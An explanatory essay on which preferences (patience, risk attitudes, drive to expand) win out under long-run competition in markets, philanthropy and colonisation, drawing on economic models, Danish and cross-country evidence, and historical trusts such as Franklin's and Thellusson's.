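# Which preferences survive long-run competition: patience, attitudes to risk and the drive to expand

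## What does it mean for a preference to survive competition?

People, firms and organisms have different preferences, which affect how they use their resources. A household that cares more about its future saves more, and an investor who dislikes risk puts less into shares. If each reinvests the proceeds, these choices affect how much each controls later. After long enough, those with some preferences may own most of the resources, and those with others almost none.

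Economists, biologists and a few writers on the far future have studied this sorting. Darwin credited Malthus's essay on population with inspiring him, but for about a century biology had little influence on economics in return. Economists began to use natural selection regularly in their arguments only after the Second World War, as Blume and Easley recount in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (2008).

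### How shares compound

The relevant measure is wealth share, the fraction of all resources in an economy or population that an agent, or a type of agent, holds. If two equal fortunes grow at 5% and 4% a year, they differ by less than 1% after one year, but the ratio of the larger to the smaller is multiplied by 1.05/1.04 every year.

| Years | Ratio of the two fortunes | Share of the faster one |
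|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 100 | 2.6 to 1 | 72% |
| 200 | 6.8 to 1 | 87% |
| 500 | 120 to 1 | 99.2% |
| 1,000 | 14,000 to 1 | 99.993% |

The slower fortune never shrinks. Over 500 years it grows more than 300 million times over, and its share still falls below 1%.

The logarithm of the ratio of the faster-growing fortune to the slower one rises by the same amount each year, ln(1.05) − ln(1.04), or about 0.0096. A head start therefore only delays the point at which the faster fortune catches up. If it begins a thousand times smaller than its rival, it draws level after about 720 years. This result depends heavily on the assumption that the two growth rates stay apart, at least on average, for centuries.

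A type *vanishes* if its share goes to zero over time, *survives* if its share does not go to zero, and *dominates* if its share goes to one. Massari (2019), in *Market selection in large economies*, uses the same terms for groups of traders, measured by consumption. Survival is a weak condition. A trader whose consumption keeps returning to some fixed level, at ever longer intervals, survives, though Blume and Easley call such a trader negligible. Kogan, Ross and colleagues (2009), in *Market Selection*, call an agent extinct only if its share goes to zero with probability one, so an agent with even a small chance of keeping a positive share survives. Several types can survive together, in which case none dominates. Because these definitions concern limits, a proof that a type vanishes may not show how long that takes.

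### Patience and attitudes to risk

The discount rate, written ρ, is the yearly rate at which an agent marks down future satisfaction. Suppose an agent can have 100 units of satisfaction today or 104 in a year. At a discount rate of 2% the later amount is worth 104/1.02, about 102, so the agent waits. At 6% it is worth about 98, and the agent takes the 100 now. A patient agent is one with a low discount rate. Discounting compounds just as interest does: satisfaction a century away counts for about 14% of its face value at 2% a year, and for about 0.3% at 6%. (Many papers use the discount factor β instead, the weight an agent puts on next year's satisfaction, which is 1/(1 + ρ).)

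Relative risk aversion, written γ, measures how fast the value of an extra unit falls as consumption rises. Most of the models use a family of utility functions in which γ is a constant:

$$u(c) = \frac{c^{1-\gamma} - 1}{1-\gamma}$$

Here the value of one more unit of consumption is proportional to $c^{-\gamma}$. When consumption doubles, that value stays the same if γ is 0, halves if γ is 1 and falls to a quarter if γ is 2. An agent with γ = 0 is risk-neutral and cares only about the average outcome. As γ approaches 1, the formula turns into the logarithm of consumption, so this case is called logarithmic utility.

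Agents with different attitudes to risk value the same coin toss differently. Suppose heads leaves an agent with 200 to consume and tails leaves 50. A risk-neutral agent values the toss at its average, 125. An agent with logarithmic utility values it at 100, because doubling consumption raises utility by as much as halving it lowers utility. An agent with γ = 2 values it at only 80. If the alternative is a certain 110, only the risk-neutral agent chooses the toss. If it is a certain 90, the logarithmic agent does too.

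In standard models γ also determines how readily an agent postpones consumption for a higher return. Economists call this the elasticity of intertemporal substitution, and in these models it equals 1/γ. The same number therefore sets both an agent's attitude to risk and its response to interest rates. This convenient assumption matters a good deal once agents choose how much to save.

### Average return and long-run growth

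When returns are steady, the fortune with the highest return eventually becomes the largest. The average return is a poor guide when returns are risky, and *The time interpretation of expected utility theory* (Peters and Adamou, 2018) uses a simple gamble to show why. A gambler tosses a fair coin again and again, and each toss either raises the gambler's whole fortune by 50% or cuts it by 40%. The average result of one toss is a gain of 5%.

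A gambler who starts with 100 and tosses twice faces four equally likely results: 225, 90, 90 and 36. Their average is 110.25, a gain of 5% a round, but three of the four are losses. One win and one loss, in either order, multiply a fortune by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, and over many tosses wins and losses come in nearly equal numbers. So a typical fortune shrinks by 10% every two rounds, or about 5% a round.

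After 100 rounds, the average fortune is about 13,000 units and the median is about half a unit. Roughly one gambler in seven is ahead, and only one in a hundred is above the average. *Cooperation in a non-Ergodic World on a Network* (2024), which works through the same gamble, attributes the gap to a few enormous fortunes that raise the average while almost everyone else has close to nothing.

The general rule comes from taking logarithms. Write $R_t$ for the factor by which round t multiplies the fortune, and $W_T$ for the fortune after T rounds. Multiplication turns into addition, and the law of large numbers applies to the sum:

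$$\frac{1}{T}\ln\frac{W_T}{W_0} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln R_t \;\longrightarrow\; E[\ln R]$$

The limit is the long-run growth rate. For this gamble it is ½ ln 1.5 + ½ ln 0.6, or about −0.053. For a fortune that fluctuates continuously, with average growth μ and volatility σ, it is μ − σ²/2. An asset with an average growth rate of 8% and a volatility of 20% therefore grows at 6% in the long run, but with a volatility of 40% it would not grow at all.

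An agent with logarithmic utility ranks gambles by the same expected logarithm, so it turns this one down. Choosing stakes to maximise the expected logarithm is called the Kelly rule. A risk-neutral agent accepts the gamble every time. Peters and Adamou take this as a failure of expected utility theory, the standard account in which agents maximise their average utility. Peter Wakker, Tong Wang and Jason Doctor have rejected Peters's wider programme as a product of elementary errors, according to the Tinbergen Institute's *Views of fellows Peter Wakker and Tong Wang on the ergodicity problem* (2020).

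The argument about selection does not depend on who is right. A risk-neutral gambler can know that ruin is likely and still think, without making a mistake, that a tiny chance of a huge fortune is worth it. Even so, the gambler's fortune will very probably vanish. But this result depends on each gambler betting alone. If a large group toss separate coins and pool the proceeds after every round, their wealth grows at close to 5%.

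### Alchian and Friedman

This arithmetic does not depend on why anyone saved or gambled. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, Alchian (1950) built a theory of the firm in which survival likewise does not depend on motive. He began with a problem in the textbook account, in which managers maximise profit. Under uncertainty, each action has a range of possible outcomes. One action may have a higher mean and another a narrower spread, and the goal of maximising profit does not determine which to choose. Alchian proposed looking at results instead. Firms that make profits stay in business and firms that make losses disappear, whatever reasoning, if any, led to their decisions.

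In his illustration, thousands of travellers leave Chicago on roads they pick at random, and only one road has petrol stations. An observer who knows which one can predict where there will still be traffic later, although no driver planned anything. If the stations move to another road, the traffic moves with them, even though no traveller has changed course.

He also gave a business example. Suppose wages rise and every businessman says he does not adjust his workforce. Firms that already used less labour per unit of capital now have a cost advantage and survive more often, so the average firm ends up using less labour anyway.

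Alchian gave luck a large role in survival and illustrated it with an example from the mathematician Borel. In it, two million Parisians pair off and toss coins, once a second for eight hours a day, and each pair stops when the winner of the first toss loses the lead. After ten years, a hundred or so pairs would still be playing. If the players left the game to their heirs, a dozen pairs would still be playing after a thousand years. The survival of a firm or family fortune for a century is therefore weak evidence of skill unless we know how many started.

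He also argued that competition rewards those who do better than their actual rivals. "As in a race, the award goes to the relatively fastest," he wrote, even if every runner loafs.

In 1953 Milton Friedman made a stronger claim than Alchian, who had required only that surviving firms make positive profits. Friedman argued that a firm whose behaviour happens to match informed maximisation will prosper and acquire the means to expand, while a firm whose behaviour does not will lose resources. He concluded that economists may treat firms as if they maximised returns, because natural selection "helps to validate the hypothesis" (quoted in Blume and Easley, *Market Competition and Selection*, 2007). Stephen Enke had argued in 1951 that if firms compete hard enough, only those close to the best possible position earn enough to stay, which connects Alchian's claim to Friedman's. *One analogy can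 hide another* (2009), a history of Alchian's article, finds that both sides of a later dispute, evolutionary economists and mainstream defenders of maximisation, view the article favourably and claim him as their own.

Friedman's step from survival to maximisation has drawn two objections that bear on preferences generally. Tjalling Koopmans replied in 1957 that if selection is the reason to believe in maximisation, economists should model the selection and see what comes out. Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner did something like that in 1999, and Blume and Easley summarise the result. A firm that maximises the expected discounted value of its dividends keeps only a limited reserve and pays out the rest, so sooner or later a run of losses bankrupts it. Firms that follow certain other rules have a chance of lasting for ever. The maximising firm serves its owners' preferences as well as any firm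 could, and it still dies. (Whether investors with mistaken beliefs also die out is a separate test of Friedman's claim.)

### Behaviour, preferences and beliefs

Alchian's travellers chose their roads at random, so his example concerns only behaviour. A claim that competition favours a *preference* must also link preferences to behaviour, because agents' wealth and number of offspring depend on what they do, which depends on their beliefs as well as their wants. Blume and Easley therefore describe each trader by a utility function, a discount factor and a belief about how likely future events are.

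A bettor with logarithmic utility who divides his fortune between heads and tails on every toss of a fair coin splits it in proportion to the probabilities he assigns. If he wrongly thinks heads has a 60% chance, he puts 60% on heads. Another bettor who knows the coin is fair, but cares one and a half times as much about consumption after heads as after tails, makes the same bet. Both fall behind someone who splits the money evenly, by about 2% a toss on average. Competition drives out the 60/40 bet, but no one can tell from the record of bets and winnings whether it has eliminated a false belief or an unusual preference. Kogan and colleagues make the general point that agents with wrong beliefs are observationally equivalent to agents with correct beliefs whose utility depends on which events occur.

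One preference can also produce different behaviour in different circumstances. A patient person who expects thieves to take their savings may save very little.

Economists who use biology to explain human wants face the same gap. In *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, Rayo and Robson (2012) model natural selection as setting an individual's utility function. The individual then takes the action with the highest expected utility, and that action, together with chance, determines fitness. They ask why people care about anything besides offspring. In their model, the extra utility from an action does not depend only on what the action adds to fitness, so selection can favour wants for things other than reproduction. In *The Evolutionary Foundations of Preferences*, Robson and Samuelson (2026) also trace how preferences shape behaviour and how behaviour leads to different rates of growth.

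A preference also needs some way to last. In biology, offspring can inherit it. Alchian's nearest equivalent was imitation, but firms that copy a successful rival copy its conduct and may know nothing of its motives. Blume and Easley insist that their own models are not biological, since markets have no obvious counterpart to genes. In their models, money shifts towards traders who use some decision rules and away from those who use others. These traders live for ever, so the models assume that preferences last. In real markets, a patient saver's heirs may inherit the money without being patient themselves.

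### Three arenas

Economists have studied competition through saving and trading in the most detail. In this kind of competition, agents increase their share of total wealth through how much they save and what they invest in. In reproduction, lineages grow as a share of the population, and a preference spreads if its holders leave more descendants who also hold it.

The third arena, the settling of new territory, is so far almost entirely theoretical at the interstellar scale that interests its main author, the economist Robin Hanson. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson 1998) considers waves of colonists spreading from star to star. Hanson argued that even though nobody knows what such colonists would want, one can predict how they behave at the frontier if the speed of light limits travel, because only those whose strategies give the highest sustainable average speed stay near the leading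 edge. His summary of the paper adds the condition that nobody can enforce property rights in places not yet settled.

Some of our descendants might strip their surroundings as fast as they can, and others might disturb them as little as possible. Hanson (2008) argued in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* that which sort prevails depends on how strongly they coordinate during the crucial era. Biologists can use selection to make predictions because creatures and tribes compete with little large-scale coordination. If settlers could bind one another to common rules, the basis for such predictions would be weaker.

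## Do the most patient agents end up owning everything?

The oldest result about which preferences survive comes from Ramsey's (1928) *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, which is mainly about how much of its income a nation should save. Ramsey thought it wrong for a nation to discount the future at all, and blamed the practice on "weakness of the imagination". But families do discount the future, at different rates, and at the end of the paper he worked out what would happen if such families lived for ever. Society would split into two classes, "the thrifty enjoying bliss and the improvident at the subsistence level".

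Ramsey used "bliss" to mean the greatest satisfaction that any income could give, and he assumed that a finite income would be enough to reach it. This assumption affects who ends up in which class.

### From discount rates to ownership

Suppose a household consumes one unit less today, invests it at the interest rate r and consumes the proceeds in a year. It loses the value of one unit now and gains the value of 1 + r units later, marked down by its discount rate ρ. If it has planned well, the loss and the gain are equal:

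$$u'(c_t) = \frac{1+r}{1+\rho}\,u'(c_{t+1})$$

Here u′(c) is the value of one more unit of consumption to a household that already consumes c. If r is higher than ρ, an extra unit must be worth less next year than today, so the household must consume more next year. If r is lower than ρ, consumption must fall. When relative risk aversion γ is constant, consumption grows at about (r − ρ)/γ a year. At an interest rate of 4% and with γ = 2, a household with a discount rate of 2% raises its consumption by 1% a year, and one with a discount rate of 6% lowers it by 1% a year.

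Ramsey applied this rule to a whole society. Families with discount rates below the interest rate keep raising their consumption until they reach bliss, while those with discount rates above it keep cutting theirs until they can barely live. If bliss requires ten units of income and subsistence requires one, and a hundred families together produce 280 units, twenty families live in bliss and eighty at subsistence. Many families with quite different discount rates can coexist in Ramsey's thrifty class because each stops accumulating once it has enough.

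Later economists dropped the ceiling on satisfaction and got a starker result. Becker (1980), in *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium*, studied households that earn wages and can own capital but cannot borrow. He looked for a steady state, in which every household's consumption and capital stay constant.

In a steady state the interest rate cannot be above any household's discount rate, because that household would then keep raising its consumption. It also cannot be below all of them, because every owner of capital would then run down their capital, and its return would rise as it became scarce. The interest rate must therefore equal the lowest discount rate. At that rate the most patient household is content to keep its capital constant. All the others would like to consume more now and less later, but they have no savings left and cannot borrow, so they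 consume their wages, and the most patient household owns all the capital.

But the most patient household can own all the capital without consuming all the output. Take two households that supply equal labour, with discount rates of 1% and 3%. Suppose wages take two thirds of output and capital wears out at 5% a year. The interest rate settles at 1%, and the capital stock is worth about five and a half years of output. The patient household owns all of it and consumes 39% of output. The other owns none and consumes its wages, which are 33% of output. (The remaining 28% replaces worn-out capital.) The gap is small because capital is so plentiful that it earns its owner little. The impatient household therefore survives if we measure survival by consumption, but not if we measure it by ownership of capital.

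Becker's theorem describes a steady state but does not show that an economy reaches it. Mitra and Sorger (2013), in *On Ramsey's conjecture*, proved that it does when time is continuous, as in Ramsey's paper. Whatever the starting distribution of wealth, the most patient household owns all the capital from some finite date onwards, and prices and consumption then converge to their steady-state values.

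The result is weaker when time moves in discrete periods, as in Becker's own model. Becker and Ciprian Foias showed in 1987 that every household except the most patient one repeatedly runs out of capital, but an impatient household may rebuild its savings in between. Economists have since found examples in which the economy cycles or behaves chaotically. In one, from 2012, even the most patient household keeps returning to zero capital. These exceptions depend on the form of the production function, and extra assumptions about it rule them out.

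### How fast the gap opens

The speed depends on how much of its wealth each household spends. If wealth earns a constant return r and γ is constant, the best plan is to spend a fixed fraction of wealth every year. Trammell (2024), in *Dynamic Public Good Provision under Time Preference Heterogeneity*, gives the fraction, which in the notation used here is

$$\frac{\rho + (\gamma - 1)\,r}{\gamma}$$

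With logarithmic utility, γ is 1, so the interest rate drops out and the fraction is ρ. A higher interest rate increases the return on saving, which is a reason to spend less now, but it also makes the household richer over its lifetime, which is a reason to spend more. With logarithmic utility, these effects cancel exactly.

So a household with a discount rate of 1% spends 1% of its wealth each year, and one with a rate of 3% spends 3%. At an interest rate of 5%, their fortunes grow by 4% and 2% a year. At 2%, the patient household's fortune grows by 1% a year and the other's shrinks by 1%. Either way, the ratio of the patient household's wealth to the other's grows at a continuously compounded rate of 2% a year, which multiplies it by $e^{2}$, or about 7.4, every century. If the patient household starts with 1% of their combined wealth, it catches up after about 230 years.

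Higher risk aversion slows this down, because each household is then less willing to shift consumption over time. If both households have the same γ, the gap between their growth rates is the gap between their discount rates divided by γ. At γ = 2, the ratio grows only 2.7-fold a century.

When γ is below 1, a sufficiently patient household has no best plan. With γ = 0.5 and an interest rate of 5%, this happens at any discount rate of 2.5% or less. Whatever fraction of its wealth the household spends, it would do better to spend a smaller one, but spending nothing forever is the worst plan. The household could outgrow every rival by postponing consumption indefinitely, and would then get no benefit from its wealth.

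### When households can borrow

In Becker's model, impatient households keep their wages because nobody will lend against that income. Ramsey had assumed that such households could borrow until interest payments left them just enough to stay alive. According to Mitra and Sorger, Truman Bewley showed in 1982 that with complete markets, where people can sell claims on all their future income, all but the most patient households consume nothing after some finite time.

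For example, two households each receive half of a constant flow of goods forever. They have logarithmic utility, discount rates of 1% and 3%, and can lend to each other freely. Wealth here means the present value of everything a household will receive, less its debts, so they start equally rich. Since total consumption is constant, any rise in one household's consumption must equal the fall in the other's. The interest rate is therefore the average of the two discount rates, weighted by each household's share of consumption.

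| Years | Ratio of patient to impatient wealth | Patient household's share of wealth | Patient household's share of consumption | Interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 25% | 2.5% |
| 100 | 7.4 | 88% | 71% | 1.6% |
| 200 | 55 | 98% | 95% | 1.1% |
| 300 | 403 | 99.8% | 99.3% | 1.01% |

For the first 55 years the impatient household consumes more than its income, and the patient household lends it the difference. After that the impatient household pays the patient one, and the payments keep growing, reaching about 90% of its income after 200 years. Given its preferences, the extra early consumption was worth the later payments, though the descendants who make them might disagree. Meanwhile, the interest rate falls towards the discount rate of the most patient household. Christian Gollier and Richard Zeckhauser derived the same drift for a wider class of such economies in 2005.

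Logarithmic utility is not essential to this result. When two households trade freely at the same prices, the ratio of their marginal utilities, each discounted back to the start, stays constant over time. Writing P for the patient household and I for the impatient one, and k for a constant that depends on their initial wealth,

$$\frac{u_P'(c_P)}{u_I'(c_I)} = k\left(\frac{1+\rho_P}{1+\rho_I}\right)^{t}$$

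The right-hand side shrinks to zero. If total resources are bounded, the patient household's consumption is bounded too, so the value of an extra unit to it cannot fall to zero. The value of an extra unit to the impatient household must therefore rise without limit, which means that its consumption goes to zero. The shape of the utility functions affects only how long this takes. Blume and Easley proved the general version, in which traders may also disagree about the future: with complete markets, discount factors and beliefs alone determine who survives, and with incomplete markets utility functions can matter as well. (In an economy that grows without limit, attitudes to risk count beside patience even when markets are complete.)

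The crucial assumption is that debts bind for ever. In the table, people give up most of their income because of what their ancestors borrowed two centuries earlier, but in most countries heirs can refuse a parent's debts. Becker's model, in which the impatient keep their wages, is therefore the better guide to what impatient families could lose. *Ramsey Equilibrium with Liberal Borrowing* studies an intermediate case, in which households can borrow against two periods of future wages, and gives an example where the economy cycles for ever instead of settling down.

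### Ties and newcomers

Mitra and Sorger assume that a single household is the most patient. If several tie, they can own all the capital together without any one of them owning it all. Once the interest rate reaches their shared discount rate, each chooses to keep the capital it has, so their shares depend on their starting wealth and the path to the steady state.

When two households are almost equally patient, the more patient one takes a very long time to pull ahead. With logarithmic utility and discount rates of 1.0% and 1.1%, the ratio of its wealth to the other's takes about 2,300 years to grow tenfold. In a large population, many households will have discount rates close to the lowest, so the theorem's result that one household ends up owning everything is of little practical interest. Clearly impatient households lose their share of wealth much sooner.

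The models also depend on families behaving like one person who never dies. Ramsey also considered people who start their working lives with nothing, care nothing for their heirs and spend all their savings before they die. Patient people still save more than impatient ones, but no class ends up owning everything, because each generation starts again from zero. For a given interest rate, each class holds a constant amount of capital, and classes that discount the future at a rate above the interest rate are on average in debt.

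Population growth can have a similar effect even if nobody dies. *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation* (Bouché and Pakhnin, 2025) models an economy in which new agents who live forever keep arriving with no wealth. In some cases the most patient still end up with all the capital, and in others less patient agents hold some of it too. A likely reason follows from the consumption rule. To keep capital per head constant as the population grows, the most patient must keep accumulating, which they do only if the interest rate is above their discount rate. If it is also above the next-lowest discount rate, agents with that rate will save too. Bouché and Pakhnin show that public debt, a tax on wages or a subsidy to capital can move an economy from the first outcome to the second without changing anyone's preferences.

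### Discount rates that change with wealth

The argument so far assumes that a household's discount rate stays the same as it gets richer. Hirofumi Uzawa proposed in 1968 that the discount rate rises with consumption, and Larry Epstein and Allan Hynes developed the idea in 1983. If they are right, the most patient household becomes less patient as it gets richer and stops accumulating wealth before it owns everything.

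Suppose household A has a discount rate of 1% plus one percentage point for every 50,000 it consumes a year. Household B's rate starts at 2% and rises in the same way. At an interest rate of 3%, A is content to consume 100,000 a year and B 50,000. If B's consumption drops to 40,000, its discount rate falls to 2.8%, which is below the interest rate, so B saves until its consumption is back at 50,000. A's greater patience makes it richer than B, but both households keep their wealth.

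Uzawa's assumption is hard to reconcile with the common view that poverty makes it harder to wait. If discount rates fall as consumption rises, small differences in wealth grow. Suppose interest is again 3% and two households have identical preferences, with a discount rate of 5% minus one percentage point for every 50,000 consumed. The household that consumes 110,000 has a discount rate of 2.8% and keeps getting richer, while the one that consumes 90,000 has a rate of 3.2% and gets poorer. An observer would later find that the rich are patient and the poor are not, and might conclude that patience had caused the gap in wealth, when one household had just started out richer.

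### The patient donor

Trammell, an economist at Oxford, studied differences in patience in philanthropy, where they have more extreme effects. In his model, two donors support the same cause and care only about total spending on it, not who pays. Each has a fixed sum to give and can invest whatever it has not yet given. They differ only in their discount rates.

A patient household spends somewhat less each year than an impatient one, but a patient donor at first gives nothing, because the impatient donor is already spending more in the early years than the patient donor would choose. The patient donor saves its money for later, when it will be needed more. The impatient donor expects this and spends its whole budget early. In the simplest equilibrium, the impatient donor therefore pays for everything up to a certain date, and the patient donor pays for everything after it.

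With logarithmic utility, and with B for each donor's initial budget, Trammell's formula for the date of the handover becomes

$$t^{*} = \frac{1}{\rho_I}\,\ln\!\left(1 + \frac{B_I\,\rho_I}{B_P\,\rho_P}\;e^{\rho_P/\rho_I \,-\, 1}\right)$$

The next table uses discount rates of 1% and 3% and a return of 5% a year on investments.

| Patient donor's share of the money at the start | Years before it gives anything | Growth of its fund by then |
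|---|---|---|
| 50% | 31 | 4.7-fold |
| 10% | 90 | 90-fold |
| 1% | 168 | 4,400-fold |

At the handover the impatient donor has nothing left, so the patient donor holds all the remaining money for the cause, even if it started with only 1%. If two households have the same discount rates as these donors, the impatient household's share keeps shrinking but never reaches zero.

The impatient donor gains from being able to spend first, because it can leave the patient donor to fund the cause later. It therefore spends its budget over a shorter period, and total spending on the cause falls by about half on the day the patient donor takes over. If the two donors have equal budgets, this handover comes after 31 years, but it would come after 46 if they had to commit to their plans at the same moment. Both donors could do better if they cooperated. Trammell shows that the game has many other equilibria,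 including every outcome that both prefer to this one. He concentrates on the handover because it is the only equilibrium that resembles play in a very long game with a fixed end.

Donors seem to differ in patience. Trammell cites a survey of the effective altruism community, a movement that tries to do the most good with its donations. Of the 377 people who answered a question about time preference, 44% gave a discount rate of zero and 10% gave a rate of 5% or more. A donor with a rate of zero and logarithmic utility would have no best plan, because they would always prefer to wait longer. With a rate of zero, γ = 2 and a return of 5%, a cause's only donor would spend 2.5% of their money a year.

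The patient donor waits just as long whether or not the impatient donor plans for that wait. Suppose the impatient donor cares only about its own gifts, or doubts that the patient donor will ever pay out, and so spends 3% of its fund every year forever. If their budgets are equal, the patient donor still waits 23 years.

A legal minimum on spending matters much more. American foundations must pay out at least 5% of their assets each year, and in 2021 two senators proposed payout requirements for donor-advised funds, accounts in which donors set money aside for later gifts. If a household with logarithmic utility and a discount rate of 1% has to spend 3% of its wealth a year, it loses as much as it would from a one-off wealth tax of 59%, however rich it is. A patient donor among impatient ones can lose far more, because the rule forces the donor to give while the cause already has plenty of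 money. As the donor's initial share of the money shrinks towards zero, the loss approaches the donor's whole budget.

Trammell argues that patient donors may have reason to wait even when their spending would bring benefits for decades, as with schools or research. Funding a school now starts those benefits sooner, but the alternative is more schools later. If investing the money would pay for two schools in twenty years, a patient donor may well prefer the two. He shows that the split between early and late donors survives under fairly broad conditions on when benefits arrive, though only for donors who commit to their plans at the outset.

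This reply depends on how the cost of doing good changes over time. A donor can build two schools in twenty years for the price of one today only if investments grow about 3.5% a year faster than the cost of a school. If costs rise faster than investments grow, the patient donor should spend now. Trammell (2020), in *Discounting for patient philanthropists*, allows the cost of the good, the interest rate and the discount rate all to vary over time. *A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy*, an essay on an online forum, concedes that there is no simple model of how the cost of reducing the risk of human extinction changes.

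The 2024 model also assumes that investments carry no risk and that each donor's money always goes to the cause its founder chose. These are large assumptions over the periods in the table. If a fund has a 2% chance each year of being lost to seizure, fraud or trustees with other aims, the chance that it lasts the 168 years until its first gift is about 3%. Even at 0.5% a year, it is more likely than not to be lost before then.

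## Do patient people and institutions in fact grow richer?

Patient people tend to be richer, though only modestly. The best evidence comes from Denmark, where banks and employers report people's assets, debts and earnings to the tax authorities. *Time Discounting and Wealth Inequality* (Epper, Fehr and colleagues, 2020) matched these records to the results of an experiment with real money. In 2015 the researchers invited 27,613 people in their thirties and early forties who had lived in Copenhagen as children, and 3,620 completed the experiment.

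Participants had ten blocks of points, worth about $4 a block, due in eight weeks. They could postpone any number of blocks for another eight weeks, and each postponed block grew by between 5% and 25%, depending on the question. Epper and colleagues measured patience by the average fraction of blocks a person postponed over five such questions, then ranked each person's wealth against that of others the same age.

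The most patient third ranked 6 to 7 percentiles higher in wealth than the least patient third throughout 2001 to 2015. On average, people at the top of the patience scale ranked 11.4 percentiles above people at the bottom and had about $33,000 more wealth, roughly half the median.

Patient people might be richer for reasons other than saving. For example, they stay in education longer and earn more by age 40. Epper and colleagues therefore added 70 controls, including education, income, school grades, parents' wealth and attitude to risk. The gap shrank only to 8.5 percentiles. They conclude that saving explains part of the gap, but they call this evidence suggestive because nobody can assign patience at random. Among people with less than a month's income in liquid savings, they found no clear link between patience and wealth. This fits Becker's model, in which all impatient households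 that cannot borrow end up without savings.

Patience alone accounts for only about 1% of the variation in wealth rank, and parents' wealth is about twice as good a predictor. The measure of patience is also crude. Taken literally, the choices imply average discount rates of 39% to 51% a year, and people who discounted the future that much would hardly save for retirement. The results can therefore be used to rank people by patience, but not to estimate the discount rates that the models need. A working life is also too short for much compounding. If two fortunes start out equal and one grows 2 percentage points a year faster, it is only about 50% larger after 20 years.

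### Does wealth cause patience?

Someone short of cash may take an early payment because the rent is due. After droughts in Vietnam and Ethiopia, people who had lost income showed higher discount rates. But *Negative Income Shocks Increase Discount Rates* notes that they may simply have needed food at once, in which case their preferences had not changed.

To check whether wealth comes before patience, Epper and colleagues used a 1973 survey that asked 2,548 Danes aged 18 to 21 which of three jobs they would choose. One paid an average salary from the start, another paid little for two years and well later, and the last paid very little for four years and very well after that. About three to four decades later, those who had chosen the last job ranked 7 to 8 percentiles higher in wealth than those who had chosen the first.

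People gave their answers at 18, so their wealth in middle age cannot have affected them, but growing up in a rich family could have. Epper and colleagues could not check this, because the registers do not identify most of these people's parents. When they controlled for education, income and wealth in 1983, the gap in 2001 fell from 7.7 percentiles to 3.2. The smaller figure may understate the effect of patience, since patient people might already have saved more by 1983.

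### Patient countries

The link looks much stronger across countries. *Patience and Comparative Development* (Sunde, Dohmen and colleagues, 2022) uses the Global Preference Survey, which in 2012 asked about 80,000 people in 76 countries to choose between a payment today and a larger one in a year. The choices were hypothetical, and respondents also rated their own willingness to wait. A country's average patience accounts for 39% of the variation in the logarithm of income per head. Patient countries have also grown faster since the Second World War, even compared with countries that started out equally rich.

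The link between patience and income is far weaker within countries. After controls, a one-standard-deviation rise in patience goes with income 5.6 times as high across countries, but only 19% higher across regions and 5% higher across individuals within a country. Measurement error explains part of this difference, since one person's answers are noisier than a national average. Sunde and colleagues doubt that it explains most of the difference, because the link shrinks six- or sevenfold when they compare the same individuals only with their compatriots. They suggest that patience benefits other people too, because patient people get more education and an educated population makes everyone in it more productive.

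Sunde and colleagues call their findings correlational, and something else might make countries both rich and patient. When they control for property rights and democracy, the link between patience and income falls by more than half. Where savings are not safe, even patient people may take money today rather than later. Average patience accounts for only 7% of the variation in national saving rates, which suggests that if patience does make countries rich, it does not do so mainly through saving.

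### Franklin and Thellusson

None of this evidence covers what happens to a fortune long after its owner dies. A few people have tried to keep their savings growing for that long. Benjamin Franklin, who died in 1790, left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia to lend to young married craftsmen at 5% interest. He calculated that each fund would hold £131,000 after a century. Each city would then spend £100,000 on public works and leave the rest to grow for another hundred years. He expected that remainder to reach about £4 million, or $18 million at the exchange rate of his day.

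In 1990, Boston's fund held almost $5 million and Philadelphia's a little over $2 million. Franklin's scheme of lending to craftsmen had not lasted, because craftsmen became scarce as factories replaced workshops, and the managers found other uses for the money. The two funds began with the same sum and the same instructions, but a difference in growth of less than half a percentage point a year left Boston's about twice as large as Philadelphia's.

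Both funds lasted two centuries, but their share of the economy shrank. Economic historians estimate that American output measured in dollars grew about 30,000-fold between 1790 and 1990, or a little over 5% a year. A fund that earned Franklin's full 5% and never paid anything out would have grown only about 17,000-fold. A patient saver also needed a higher return than Franklin's to gain share in a country that was adding people and territory so quickly.

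Peter Thellusson, a London merchant who died in 1797, left about £600,000 to accumulate until every son and grandson alive at his death had died, when it would pass to his descendants. At 5% a year it would have grown to more than £10 million by 1856, when the last of those sons and grandsons died. His family challenged the will and lost. Parliament, alarmed at the prospect of such large private fortunes, passed the Accumulations Act of 1800, which stopped most new trusts from reinvesting their income for more than 21 years after the founder's death.

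The Act did not apply to Thellusson's own trust. But lawsuits and poor management used up most of its gains, and his heirs eventually divided a fortune not much larger than the one he had left.

Some of these legal limits have since gone. In 2010, England and Wales abolished the limit on accumulation for new family trusts, which can now last 125 years. Several American states let family trusts last for ever. Charities in England and Wales still face the 21-year limit on accumulation, so a patient donor could not simply tell an English charity to reinvest all its income for a century before giving it away.

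### How quickly fortunes disperse

Most fortunes pass directly to heirs. Gregory Clark and Neil Cummins traced rare English surnames through records of wealth at death from 1858 to 2012. They estimated in 2015 that 70% to 75% of a family's advantage, measured in logarithms, passes from each generation to the next. At that rate, a family with 100 times the average wealth will have only two to three times the average after five generations. This is slower than the proverbial three generations from rags to riches and back, but fast compared with the centuries it takes for patient people to hold most of an economy's wealth.

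Inheritance can reduce inequality for a while. In *The Role of Bequests in Shaping Wealth Inequality*, Boserup, Kopczuk and Kreiner compared Danes aged 45 to 50 who had lost a parent with others who had not. One to three years after the death, bequests made up 26% of the heirs' average wealth. The bequests increased absolute differences in wealth but reduced relative inequality, which can happen when inheritances are less unequal than existing wealth.

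Organisations do not have to die or divide their wealth among children. Hanson asked, in *Long Legacies And Fights In A Competitive Universe*, why they do not save more. Financial returns have long been above economic growth rates, so an organisation with a long view could buy influence over the distant future cheaply. High returns are also a sign that patient owners have not taken over, since in the models the interest rate falls towards the lowest discount rate as they do. (It is a rough sign, because risk and economic growth also keep returns up.)

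Hanson's preferred explanation is that no culture has yet found a reliable general method of making long-term plans, or a group of people it can trust to hold its assets for generations. Nations and religions have put their long-term efforts into children, converts and war, because those gains are harder for leaders and managers to steal or waste.

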